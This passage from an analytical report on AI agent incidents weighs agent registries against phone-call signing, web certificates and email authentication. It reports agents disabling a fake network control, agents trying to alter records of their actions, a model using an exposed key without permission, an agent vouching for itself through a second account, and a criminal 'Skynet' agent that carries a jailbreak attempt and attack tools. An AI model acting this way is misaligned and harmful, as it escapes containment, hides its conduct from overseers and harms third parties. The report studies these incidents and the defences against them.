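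Two of the agencies' recommendations address problems that came up in the Hugging Face investigation. When developers use AI to examine an incident, the agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them, so that the investigation does not depend on a model closely related to the one being investigated. When an incident happens during training, they say developers should take care that the fix does not teach the model to hide its misconduct better. OpenAI had reason to worry about that, because agents in its tests had already tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

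After the trouble with Epoch's real website, Trajectory put agents in environments with no internet connection and gave them a fake control that appeared to block their access to the network. The agents disabled it in all three complete runs. This shows that agents will try to get past a barrier, but because the control was fake, it does not show that they could break a real one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Developers would also have to train models that are less inclined to treat a barrier as part of the task.

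Restricted network access would probably have prevented the Philadelphia tip and the first day at Epoch, and would have made the rest less likely. Restricting access does not require the rest of the internet to adopt a new standard.

### Notice to the victims

Ariel Parnes objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed", in the words of the summary of *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026). That is a little unfair to the text, in which the agencies tell developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach its target. They also recommend giving the victims' own responders a timeline and transcripts, which would have been far more useful to Hugging Face than a public apology.

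But the objection has force because the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot insist that anyone follow them. National Law Review's account of the practices also mentions no number of days within which victims should be told. ExecutiveGov reports that members of a task group on agents in NIST's consortium gave feedback on the document.

OpenAI sets its own pace for disclosing incidents. Its statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *What Also Happened*, says it is notifying outsiders "on a rolling basis", starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired an online service or otherwise harmed a third party. By late September it had notified dozens of them. It publishes anonymised summaries and lets the victims decide whether to identify themselves. Thezvi complains that these disclosures arrive slowly and on Friday afternoons, when few people are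 reading the news. The anonymity is easier to defend than the timing, since a victim may not want to reveal a weakness it hasn't yet fixed.

OpenAI has also promised to publish individual reports of misalignment sooner, even when it has not fully corrected the behaviour. The first batch, in September, included an incident OpenAI had discovered in May. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model used an exposed access key without permission while answering a routine question about earnings in a California county.

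A legal deadline would shorten some of these delays. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. A similar rule for agents would have shortened the nine days that Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police, but not the two months or more before Anthropic knew. Only better monitoring by the developer or a label that the police could read would have shortened that earlier period.

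### Liability

AI Central reports that by early October, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish that a company broke the law.

The anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity may fit these cases badly, because it punishes intentional access and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. The problem in Amazon's case was different, because the Ninth Circuit decided that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. A laboratory would find it harder to point to someone else, since its tests have no customer.

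Negligence is a more natural claim. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss. National Law Review expects the agencies' voluntary practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. A company that ran agents without an allowlist or a working shutdown might then have to explain why it ignored published advice. The benchmark is harder to apply to tests before October, but Hugging Face could still cite OpenAI's admission about early signals.

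The agents' identity would hardly be in dispute in such a case, because OpenAI has already acknowledged them as its own. Identity would matter more to the owner of a small website, who cannot sue without knowing whose agent it was. A signed label in the website's logs would be good evidence of that. However, the owner may have suffered no loss that a court could value in money. The Philadelphia police had no such loss either, since the false tip they received never left the spam folder. Legal action by a state could make more sense for harms like these, which are small for each victim but affect many.

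Liability could also make companies slower to disclose intrusions. If a laboratory finds in its logs that its agent entered another organisation's system months ago, and nobody has traced the intrusion, disclosing it may bring a lawsuit that the laboratory could avoid by staying silent. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by penalising late notice separately from the intrusion, and more heavily. Labels would reduce it further, since a company gains less from silence when the victim already knows which company ran the agent.

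Responsibility for the intrusion would be hardest to divide in the Epoch case. Trajectory seems to come first, because it wrote the instructions, ran the agents and lacked permission. Google could say that a customer had pushed its model to extremes. Epoch could reply that the model's safeguards were on and that nobody had told it to impersonate anyone. A court would need the transcripts to decide between them, which further supports the agencies' advice to preserve the logs, including records of actions that an agent proposed and the system rejected.

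## Criminal agents with no reason to register

The AI laboratories eventually admitted their agents' intrusions, but a criminal has no reputation to protect by doing so and nothing to gain from registering an agent. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent whose operators had avoided opening an account with an AI company. They had designed it to use AI models that strangers had left open to the internet, break into other computers, and install software that would earn them cryptocurrency.

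### An agent that runs on other people's models

Symantec caught the agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that records what intruders do. It imitated an AI service with no password. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the operators sent the decoy the agent's entire working prompt during the summer, expecting a real model to act on it. Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar reported that the prompt came with about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking in, stealing data and controlling infected machines. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the model was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

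The decoy recorded the prompt but did not run the tools, so Symantec observed only a plan for an attack. The prompt included a long attempt to get commercial models to ignore their safety rules, but the capture cannot show whether this worked on any real model. The 100,000 steps are a limit the operators set, not the number the agent took. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these included general searches for open models and attempts to use stolen keys, so the total does not measure this agent's activity.

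A day after the prompt, a second request reached the decoy from a different address. It carried a disguised script that would have installed mining software. Help Net Security calls the address "rotated", which implies the same operators sent both requests. The timing and purpose fit that explanation but do not prove it.

Press coverage went further than this evidence. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, presented the agent as already at work, and Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* introduced it alongside recent incidents caused by agents "out of control". But this agent was meant to be under its operators' control. They wrote the goals, chose the tools and deliberately removed the step where a human approves each action. The model would have picked the targets and the order of attack. It is therefore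 a criminal agent, and it is worrying mainly because it needs so little skill to operate. The researchers said that none of its techniques was new, but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign.

Using someone else's model saves the operators money and hides them from the company that made it, which might otherwise ban their account. The security company Sysdig, which studied a similar operation, describes the capacity of exposed private models as "unmetered and unattributed". Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. Ollama requires no password unless the server's owner sets one. Infobae also describes an underground shop that resold stolen access to more than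 30 AI providers.

Symantec distinguishes two groups of victims: the owners of the exposed models, who pay for the computing, and the owners of the servers that the agent attacks. A registry would have protected neither group. Someone who has not set a password on a model server is unlikely to check visitors against a registry, and the agent's tools were meant to enter the second group's servers through flaws in their software. Passwords and software updates would have helped far more. Identity records could mislead investigators, because a request made with a stolen key points to the key's owner.

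### Documents from Tajikistan and a breach in Spain

The security company CloudSek had stronger evidence of a successful attack, because the hackers had left one of their servers exposed. Satter's Reuters article, *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*, describes CloudSek's findings, published on 11 November 2026. The hackers used Hermes, an open-source framework for running agents, to steal more than 2,000 documents related to Tajikistan's national security. They began scouting in mid-August and broke into the government's electronic document system about two weeks later. CloudSek said the humans told Hermes what to do, and Hermes planned and ran the attacks, kept notes and wrote reports.

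CloudSek attributed the theft to Silent Lynx, a group that other researchers have tied to Kazakhstan. The hackers spoke Russian, worked Kazakh business hours and often reached their server through a home internet connection in Kazakhstan. The first two clues are weak, since Tajikistan is in the same time zone and many people across the region speak Russian. The home connection is better evidence, although hackers can route their traffic through someone else's. None of this shows that the Kazakh government ordered the theft. But the hackers' carelessness revealed more than a registry would have, because spies would not have registered under their own names.

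Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced in September that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. Its post, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, describes a third party who apparently used the agent as an instrument, which would make this another criminal agent. Biometric Update left open in its report whether anyone sent the agent. The AEPD cautions that its information comes from the organisation that suffered the breach and still needs analysis, and that one notification does not establish a trend.

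The agent logged in before it searched for weaknesses inside the system. Whether it had a stolen password, a guessed one or an account of its own, the system accepted it as a legitimate user. According to EFE's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026), Francisco Pérez Bes, the agency's deputy director, concluded from this that an agent that obtains an account or key with excessive permissions can reach several services before anyone notices unusual behaviour.

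The identity industry has proposed its own remedies. Biometric Update describes a verifiable form of the LEI, the company code from the invoice example, that would let a website check which organisation an agent acts for and what that organisation allows it to do. This would have kept the Spanish intruder out only if the website had required the credential at every login. A site that also serves ordinary customers could hardly do that, and an agent with a customer's password could log in as the customer. iProov, a biometrics company, has published an experimental specification for requiring a human to approve sensitive actions. Requiring approval before each change to personal data might have limited the damage, but only if the approval had to come from the real account holder.

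### What default refusal would gain and cost

A registry constrains criminals only if relying parties reject unregistered agents by default. Otherwise, a criminal can stay unregistered and carry on. The following numbers are invented to show how the policy works.

Suppose 10,000 agents visit a shop and 1% of them are malicious. At first, 20% of the honest agents and 5% of the malicious ones are registered. Later, registration becomes normal, and these figures rise to 95% and 50%.

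| Result of default refusal | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents admitted | 1,980 | 9,405 |
| Malicious agents admitted | 5 | 50 |
| Malicious share of those admitted | 0.25% | 0.53% |
| Honest agents turned away | 7,920 (80%) | 495 (5%) |
| Malicious agents turned away | 95 | 50 |

Suppose *m* is the malicious share of all agents, *b* is the fraction of malicious agents that register and *h* is the fraction of honest agents that do. The malicious share of admitted agents is then *mb* / (*mb* + (1 − *m*)*h*), which is close to *m* times *b*/*h* when *m* is small. Early on, *b*/*h* is 5/20, so refusal cuts the malicious share to about a quarter of its original 1%. Later, *b*/*h* is 50/95, so refusal cuts it only to about half. If malicious agents registered at the same rate as honest ones, refusal would not reduce the share.

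In the early period, the shop turns away about 83 honest agents for every malicious one. If it earns $5 from each honest agent, refusing unregistered agents saves money only if each malicious agent would have cost it more than about $417. In the later period, the shop turns away about ten honest agents for every malicious one, and the threshold falls to about $50. A bank that handles large transfers might therefore refuse unregistered agents long before a shop that sells kettles does.

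This makes it hard to get from the early period to the later one. Honest operators have little reason to register until many shops refuse unregistered agents, but the first shops to refuse would lose most of their honest agent customers. A large company could force the change, but that would bring the gatekeeping that worried critics in the Amazon dispute.

The table also assumes that the shop recognises every agent. If 60 of the 95 unregistered malicious agents in the early period passed as human customers, 65 of the original 100 would get in, including the 5 that registered. Honest agents would have less reason to disguise themselves, so the policy would mostly turn away unregistered agents that are open about being agents. It also applies only to visitors who ask for admission, whereas Symantec's agent was designed to find another way in.

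### Cheap names and stolen ones

If a registered name costs $10 and a successful fraud brings in $500, a criminal who needs a name will buy one. Many illegal robocalls similarly carry valid signatures now. A higher price or a check of the operator's legal identity would deter more criminals, but also hobbyists. The ratio *b*/*h* improves only if the requirement deters criminals more than honest operators.

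One criminal can also register many names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose each of the five registered criminals in the early period takes 100 names. Together they would hold 500 of the shop's 2,480 admitted names, or about 20%. If the shop lets each new agent order $50 of goods before paying, one criminal with 100 names can take $5,000, even if the shop bans each name after its first fraud.

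The shop could count domains instead of names, since extra names under one domain are free. But then a software company that runs agents for 10,000 customers under one domain would get the same allowance as a single hobbyist, and one dishonest customer could use it up.

Stolen credentials cause a different problem because they let criminals get in without registering. Suppose 20 of the 95 unregistered malicious agents in the early period use keys stolen from registered agents. Together with the five that registered, they make 25 malicious agents among the 2,005 admitted, or about 1.25%. The shop has kept out 75 of the 100 malicious agents, but it has also turned away so many honest ones that malicious agents make up a larger share of those admitted than if it had refused nobody. A shop that relaxed its other checks because every visitor had a registered key could end up worse off.

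Some attackers already create many identities inside accounts they have broken into. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes Google's research into criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts to use AI models at the companies' expense. One attacker ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another kept creating and deleting service accounts, which are meant for software rather than people, to get around usage limits. These were genuine accounts in the victim's own system, so a check of which company they belonged to would have returned the victim's name.

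### Deposits

A registry could require operators to put down a deposit for each agent and lose it if the agent did harm. This is the most direct answer to Sybil attacks, because 100 names would need 100 deposits. The deposit has to be large enough that the expected loss exceeds the gain. If a fraud brings in $500 and the registry punishes one fraud in four, the deposit must be more than $2,000. A criminal with 100 names would then have to tie up more than $200,000.

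However, a hobbyist would have to pay the same $2,000 deposit, and it would not deter a thief who expected $50,000 from a single false invoice. Somebody would also have to decide when an agent has done harm, and a business might accuse a rival's agent to make the rival lose its deposit. If a criminal used a stolen key, the registry would confiscate the deposit of the key's owner.

Blockchain developers have worked on this idea, which they call staking, and they call the penalty "slashing". *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 70 standards and proposals for the Ethereum blockchain that affect AI agents. Of the 13 that deal directly with AI or agents, only two are final. The rules are therefore unsettled, though developers may already be using the drafts.

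### Reputation

One proposal that Xia and colleagues describe gives agents a reputation registry alongside the identity registry. A shop could then admit unfamiliar agents for small purchases and trust them with larger ones as their records grew. This would burden newcomers less than a deposit, and it would give agents more to lose by abandoning a name after a fraud.

But a criminal with 100 names can have each one buy something trivial from all the others, giving every name 99 favourable reviews. An agent in the British tests tried a small version of this without being told to, using a second account to vouch for its own work, according to *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026). The registry could count only reviews from established businesses, which are harder to invent. Honest newcomers would then need one of those businesses to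 deal with them before they had a reputation, which would give established businesses power over who could enter the market.

A good reputation also gives thieves more reason to steal a key. A thief can use the owner's record to commit one large fraud, and the owner gets the bad reviews.

### Detection by behaviour

A website can also ignore names and watch what visitors do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90% of malicious agents and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Among the shop's 10,000 visitors, it would stop 90 malicious agents and turn away 198 honest ones. Default refusal in the early period stopped 95 malicious agents but turned away 7,920 honest ones, 40 times as many. More than two-thirds of the agents flagged by the detector would still be honest, so the shop should probably ask flagged agents for further proof before banning them.

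Real detectors may do much worse, and criminals will change their agents' behaviour once they learn what gives the agents away. Detectors are also hard to evaluate because confirmed cases are so rare. *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a 2024 paper, noted that most tests of AI hacking had been in controlled settings, which left its real-world use uncertain. Palisade Research's accompanying project puts a decoy online and tests visitors in two ways. It plants instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary program would ignore, and it measures response times. By June 2026, the project had recorded about 16.6 million interactions and found only 14 potential AI agents, of which three passed both tests. Agents may have been rare among the decoy's visitors, or the tests may have missed agents that ignored the planted instructions.

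Recognising an agent does not establish whether it is malicious. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes a visitor to a decoy AI service whose requests were labelled as coming from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because anyone can forge that label, the researchers sent similar Codex requests to their own servers and compared their structure with that of the visitor's requests. They matched closely, which is good evidence that the visitor was using Codex, but many honest programmers use it too. Zenity could examine this visitor's instructions because its decoy was posing as the AI model that received them. The operator of a website under attack would see only the agent's requests to the site, not the instructions behind them.

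## What authentication did for phone calls, email and websites

American phone companies already run a naming system much like the ones proposed for agents. For decades, a caller with the right equipment could make any number appear on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. Fraudsters used it to make robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, seem to come from the victim's bank or a neighbour. Since 2021, the law has required phone companies to sign calls. Websites and email have had identity checks for longer, and all three systems have run long enough to show what happened to forgery and to fraud.

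### How phone companies sign a call

The authentication system for phone calls is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, describes how it works in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules.

When a customer makes a call, their phone company creates a small data packet containing the calling number, the company's name and a grade. It signs the packet and sends it with the call, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature against the signer's public key. To get a certificate, a phone company must obtain a token from the system's administrator and present it to one of 11 approved certificate authorities. It must present the token again whenever a certificate expires.

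The grade, called an attestation level, states how much the phone company claims to know.

| Level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number |
| B | It knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the tests for A or B |

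An A therefore means that the number is not spoofed, but the caller may still be dishonest. The system also does not tell the recipient who is calling, according to the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025). Consumer groups pointed out that callers can rent numbers for temporary use (NCLC, 2026). A fraudster who rents a number can earn an A without lying about the number, just as the look-alike supplier could truthfully register its own domain.

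The phone company also assigns the grade itself, and it can be wrong. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in 2024, Steve Kramer sent voters robocalls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom put genuine signatures with an A grade on 3,978 of these calls because it had accepted its customer's false claim to have the right to use the numbers.

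### How many calls carry a signature

Congress required call authentication in a 2019 law, the TRACED Act. The largest phone companies had to comply by 30 June 2021, and smaller ones got more time. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) calls 30 June 2023 the third and last major deadline.

Five years after the first deadline, only 4,853 of 11,467 registered phone companies, or 42%, had fully installed the technology, according to an analysis by the consumer group U.S. PIRG described in ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* (2026). Even among the 34 largest or most significant companies, only 20 had installed it across their whole networks.

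The available counts of signed calls come from companies that sell protection against robocalls, and each company sees only part of the network. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company. That was the highest share TransNexus had recorded, up from 38.0% eleven months earlier (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). TNS (2026) reports that in 2025, 85% of traffic between seven of the largest carriers carried a verified signature, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

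Some calls lose their signatures on the way because the system works only on networks that use internet technology. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises complaints from eight organisations that older equipment along the route undermines the system.

### Signed robocalls

Many suspected illegal calls are signed. The Industry Traceback Group traces suspected illegal calls from one phone company to the next to find where they started. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the originating company had signed the call in 65% of that year's tracebacks. The group chooses which calls to trace, so this isn't an estimate for all illegal calls.

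The August figures from TransNexus show which grades the robocalls received. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Share of graded robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

The three levels add up to 47.5% of calls, not 54.8%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference, so the last column is approximate.

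The grades do contain some information. Robocalls made up 3.2% of calls overall, so a call with an A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. But a phone company that accepted only A calls would refuse about two-thirds of all calls. Most of the refused callers would be honest, as in the earlier calculation about refusals.

The grades are least reliable where they matter most, because a phone company that profits from robocalls has no reason to give its own calls a bad grade. TransNexus found that the ten phone companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

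The FCC quotes more direct evidence from the American Bankers Association, which analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Every A must have been wrong, but a B could have been correct, because a B does not vouch for the number. According to another filing, 48% of illegal calls had an A. The FCC did not produce these figures, and some of the organisations that produced them sell competing ways of identifying callers, but the FCC agrees that improper grades are a serious problem.

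Carelessness explains part of it. In a typical case, a customer gets its numbers from one phone company and places its calls through another, which has no record of who owns the numbers. In other cases, a reseller sits between the caller and the company that signs the call. The signing company should then give the call a B or a C, but the FCC believes vague rules have let many companies give an A.

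### Spoofing, robocalls and complaints

The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) counts complaints about spoofing separately from those about robocalls, so readers can compare forgery with abuse. The robocall column also includes some autodialled calls and junk faxes.

| Year | Spoofing complaints | Robocall complaints | Spoofing complaints per 100 robocall complaints |
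|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 139 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 124 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 101 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 102 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 88 |

From 2021 to 2024, complaints about spoofing fell by 49%, while complaints about robocalls fell by 28%. This is consistent with signatures making forgery harder and some robocallers switching to numbers they were allowed to use. The FCC (2025) described such a switch, saying that bad actors had got around its protections through the growing number of internet phone companies with access to real numbers.

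The complaint counts are still weak evidence that call signatures had an effect. One complaint can count in both columns, and people complain only about what they notice. Phone companies also expanded call blocking in these years, which would have reduced complaints with or without signatures.

A second set of complaints fell after the 2021 deadline, but the signatures may explain only part of the drop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer fraud, received 3.4 million robocall complaints in the 2021 fiscal year and about 1.1 million in 2024, according to its *Do Not Call Data Book 2025* (2025). The FTC says that these complaints had been falling since 2017, four years before the deadline, and credits its own law enforcement, including cases against internet phone companies. In 2025, robocall complaints rose again to 1.6 million, although every major deadline had passed.

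The number of robocalls has changed much less than the number of complaints. YouMail, which makes an app that blocks robocalls, estimated 44.5 billion in the first ten months of 2025, or about 4.5 billion a month (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025*, 2025). Its *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for June 2026. Before the mandate, the company's estimates came to about 4.9 billion a month in 2019 and 3.8 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. By these estimates, robocalls have fallen since 2019 but risen since 2020.

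These totals include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. ConsumerAffairs reports that scam and other unwanted calls fell from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion in 2026. The share of signed calls was rising at the time, so signatures may have helped. But over the same period, the average loss among people who reported losing money to a phone scam rose by nearly 8%, to $3,973.

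A better test would compare phone companies with different deadlines. If signing reduces spoofing, complaints about calls from companies that had to start signing in 2021 should have fallen before complaints about calls from the rest. But spoofers could have moved to the companies with later deadlines, which would make the first group look better without reducing spoofing overall.

The FCC's first official review, in 2022, judged only whether the system could authenticate caller ID information, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The agency concluded that the system could, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. That was a reasonable answer to a narrow question, and GoDaddy could probably give a similar one about its registry.

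### Who refuses a phone call

A signature blocks nothing unless somebody acts on it. Phone companies must refuse calls that come directly from any company not listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC can also cut off a listed company. It first warns the company about suspected illegal calls, then gives it a last chance to comply, and finally orders the companies that receive its calls to stop accepting them after 30 days.

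In December 2024, the FCC told 2,411 companies to correct their entries or explain why it should not remove them. Fines have been less effective. The agency fined Kramer $6 million for the Biden calls, but neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties for illegal robocalls and spoofing in 2024.

Criminals can also replace a company that the FCC cuts off. TransNexus reports that tracebacks in 2025 identified an average of 30 or more new phone companies a month. Some entries in the database used the stolen identities of other companies. About 45 tracebacks led to a hacked calling platform whose spoofed calls had an A attestation. A few companies kept signing calls with revoked certificates. Operators of an agent registry would also have to expect disposable names, stolen names and stolen keys.

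Honest phone companies could do more to keep dishonest ones out. The FCC cites one company's analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls, so it seems possible to find the worst offenders. But phone companies earn money from the calls they carry. Consumer advocates complained that one provider's partners kept accepting its scam calls after repeated tracebacks had identified that provider as the source.

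The FCC therefore proposed in May 2026 that every phone company check the owners, address, finances and legal history of any company that sends it calls. It has also become more willing to exclude companies outright. On 19 November, it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, as reported by Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

Signatures have helped most clearly with attribution. A signature identifies the company that vouched for a call, even when the grade it gave the call is wrong. Investigators then have a place to start, and other companies can keep a record of whose grades are reliable.

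### Padlocks and company names on websites

Web certificates have been very good at preventing one kind of forgery. A criminal who intercepts a customer's connection to a bank cannot normally produce a valid certificate for the bank's domain, so the browser shows a full-page warning. The browser checks the certificate on every visit and blocks the connection by default, so the customer does not have to remember to check.

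Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords or money, get around this by using a different domain. The share of phishing sites with certificates rose from about 10% in early 2017 to 83% in early 2021, according to figures from the security company PhishLabs published by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Free, automatic certificates had become available, and browsers had started to mark sites without one as "not secure", so honest and dishonest sites both got them. A certificate no longer helps to tell the two apart once nearly every site has one.

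Phishing did not decline. The same group counted about 612,000 attacks in the first quarter of 2021 and just over a million in the first quarter of 2025. Changes in reporting may explain some of the increase, but there is no sign that certificates reduced the total. Browsers now protect people from phishing mainly with lists of known malicious sites, which are based on what a site does rather than whether its name is genuine.

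Certificate authorities also tried selling a stronger identity check, called extended validation, in which they check that a legally registered company is behind the website. Browsers used to show that company's name beside the web address, often in green. Customers were meant to notice if the name was missing.

In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson and colleagues (2019) ran a very large field experiment in which they removed the company name from the address bar for some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with that of users who still saw it. Most measures of behaviour did not change. They also surveyed people about 14 variations in how browsers display names and addresses, and none significantly improved their understanding of whose login page they were looking at.

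The experiment's size makes the result hard to dismiss, even though the researchers worked for Google, which makes Chrome. It took place on genuine websites, where a missing name did no harm, but people who carry on as usual when a real bank's name disappears would probably do the same on a fake bank's site. Chrome moved the name out of the address bar later that year, and Firefox soon followed.

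The company name shown for an extended validation certificate could mislead even an attentive customer. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained one of these certificates for it. Browsers displayed the same name for his site as for the payment company Stripe, which is registered in another state. He said the company and certificate cost him $177 in total. The certificate authority had checked the facts correctly, but companies in different states can have the same name. An agent registry that verifies organisations would have to show something unique, such as the company code from the invoice example.

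### Email and the power of the large mailbox companies

Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, so anyone could send a message that appeared to come from a bank. Three standards now work together to prevent this. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a signature that the recipient can check with a key in the domain's DNS records. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass and match the domain in the visible "From" line, and lets the owner ask recipients to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

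DMARC makes it much harder to forge email from a domain if the domain's owner asks for messages that fail its checks to be rejected and recipients comply. Britain's tax authority, which fraudsters often impersonate, said in 2016 that DMARC had stopped 300 million phishing emails in its name that year. That figure doesn't show how many fraudsters switched to a similar domain.

Spammers could adopt the standards too. In 2004, soon after SPF appeared, the email security company CipherTrust reported that more spam than legitimate mail was passing the check. The spammers had listed their own servers as authorized senders for their own domains.

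Strict refusal also hurt honest senders. When Yahoo asked other companies in 2014 to reject any mail from its addresses that failed the checks, many mailing lists broke. A mailing list forwards a member's message from its own server, often after adding a footer, so the message looks forged to the recipient. Agents that pass requests through intermediaries could have the same problem.

For years, many senders didn't bother with authentication because their mail arrived without it. That changed when Gmail began requiring some form of authentication. Google said in 2023 that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had since fallen by 75%. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use all three standards. Google defined bulk senders as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. It later reported a further 65% drop in unauthenticated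 messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. Microsoft introduced similar rules in 2025.

These effects are large, but they mainly reflect compliance. An unauthenticated message is not necessarily forged, and many of those that disappeared probably came from honest companies that had changed their settings. Spam's share of the world's email hardly changed. The security company Kaspersky estimated it at 45.6% in 2023 and 47.3% in 2024, the year the bulk rules took effect. Spam that Gmail rejects still counts as sent, so Gmail's users could have received less of it even though the overall share did not fall.

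The bulk rules also covered conduct. Senders had to offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep the share of recipients who reported their mail as spam below 0.3%. Authentication let Google reliably link these complaints to a domain, judge the sender on them over time, and refuse its mail if there were too many. Without it, a forger could have ruined the record of any domain it impersonated. The drawback is that a few mailbox companies now set the terms for everyone, and a person who runs a small mail server may struggle to get messages delivered.

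### From callers and websites to agents

Software agents should check names more reliably than people do. The company name in the address bar failed because people did not look at it, but a payment agent can compare a name with its list of approved suppliers before every payment and refuse to pay if it isn't there, much as a browser rejects an invalid certificate. Ordinary software has to make the comparison, though, because an AI model can be as inconsistent as a person, as Ash was with the false Chris.

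The supply of names is a bigger problem for agents than for phone calls. The North American format allows at most 6.4 billion phone numbers, and regulators control who may hand them out. Robocallers have kept finding usable numbers despite these limits. Agent names under a single domain are free, and there are about 209 billion possible names of eight letters alone.

An agent registry would also have far more operators to watch. The FCC had 10,872 phone companies in its database in April 2026, few enough that it could consider having each one vetted by the companies that deal with it. An agent doesn't need a phone company to vouch for it, and its operator may be a hobbyist with a rented server. The closest equivalents to phone companies are registration authorities, hosting companies and AI developers, which have no comparable duty to know their customers.

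Phone companies were legally required to sign calls, yet after five years barely half arrive signed. No such law applies to agents, so email is probably the better guide to how a registry would spread. Domain names are cheap, software does the checking, and senders complied once a few large recipients threatened to reject their mail. If Amazon or a major payment company required registered names, many operators would register quickly.

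How much those companies could then learn about an agent depends on how often they deal with it. Gmail handles enough mail to notice within hours that a new domain is sending spam. A supplier's customer might deal with an unfamiliar payment agent only once, on a $50,000 payment, and would have no earlier complaints to judge it by.
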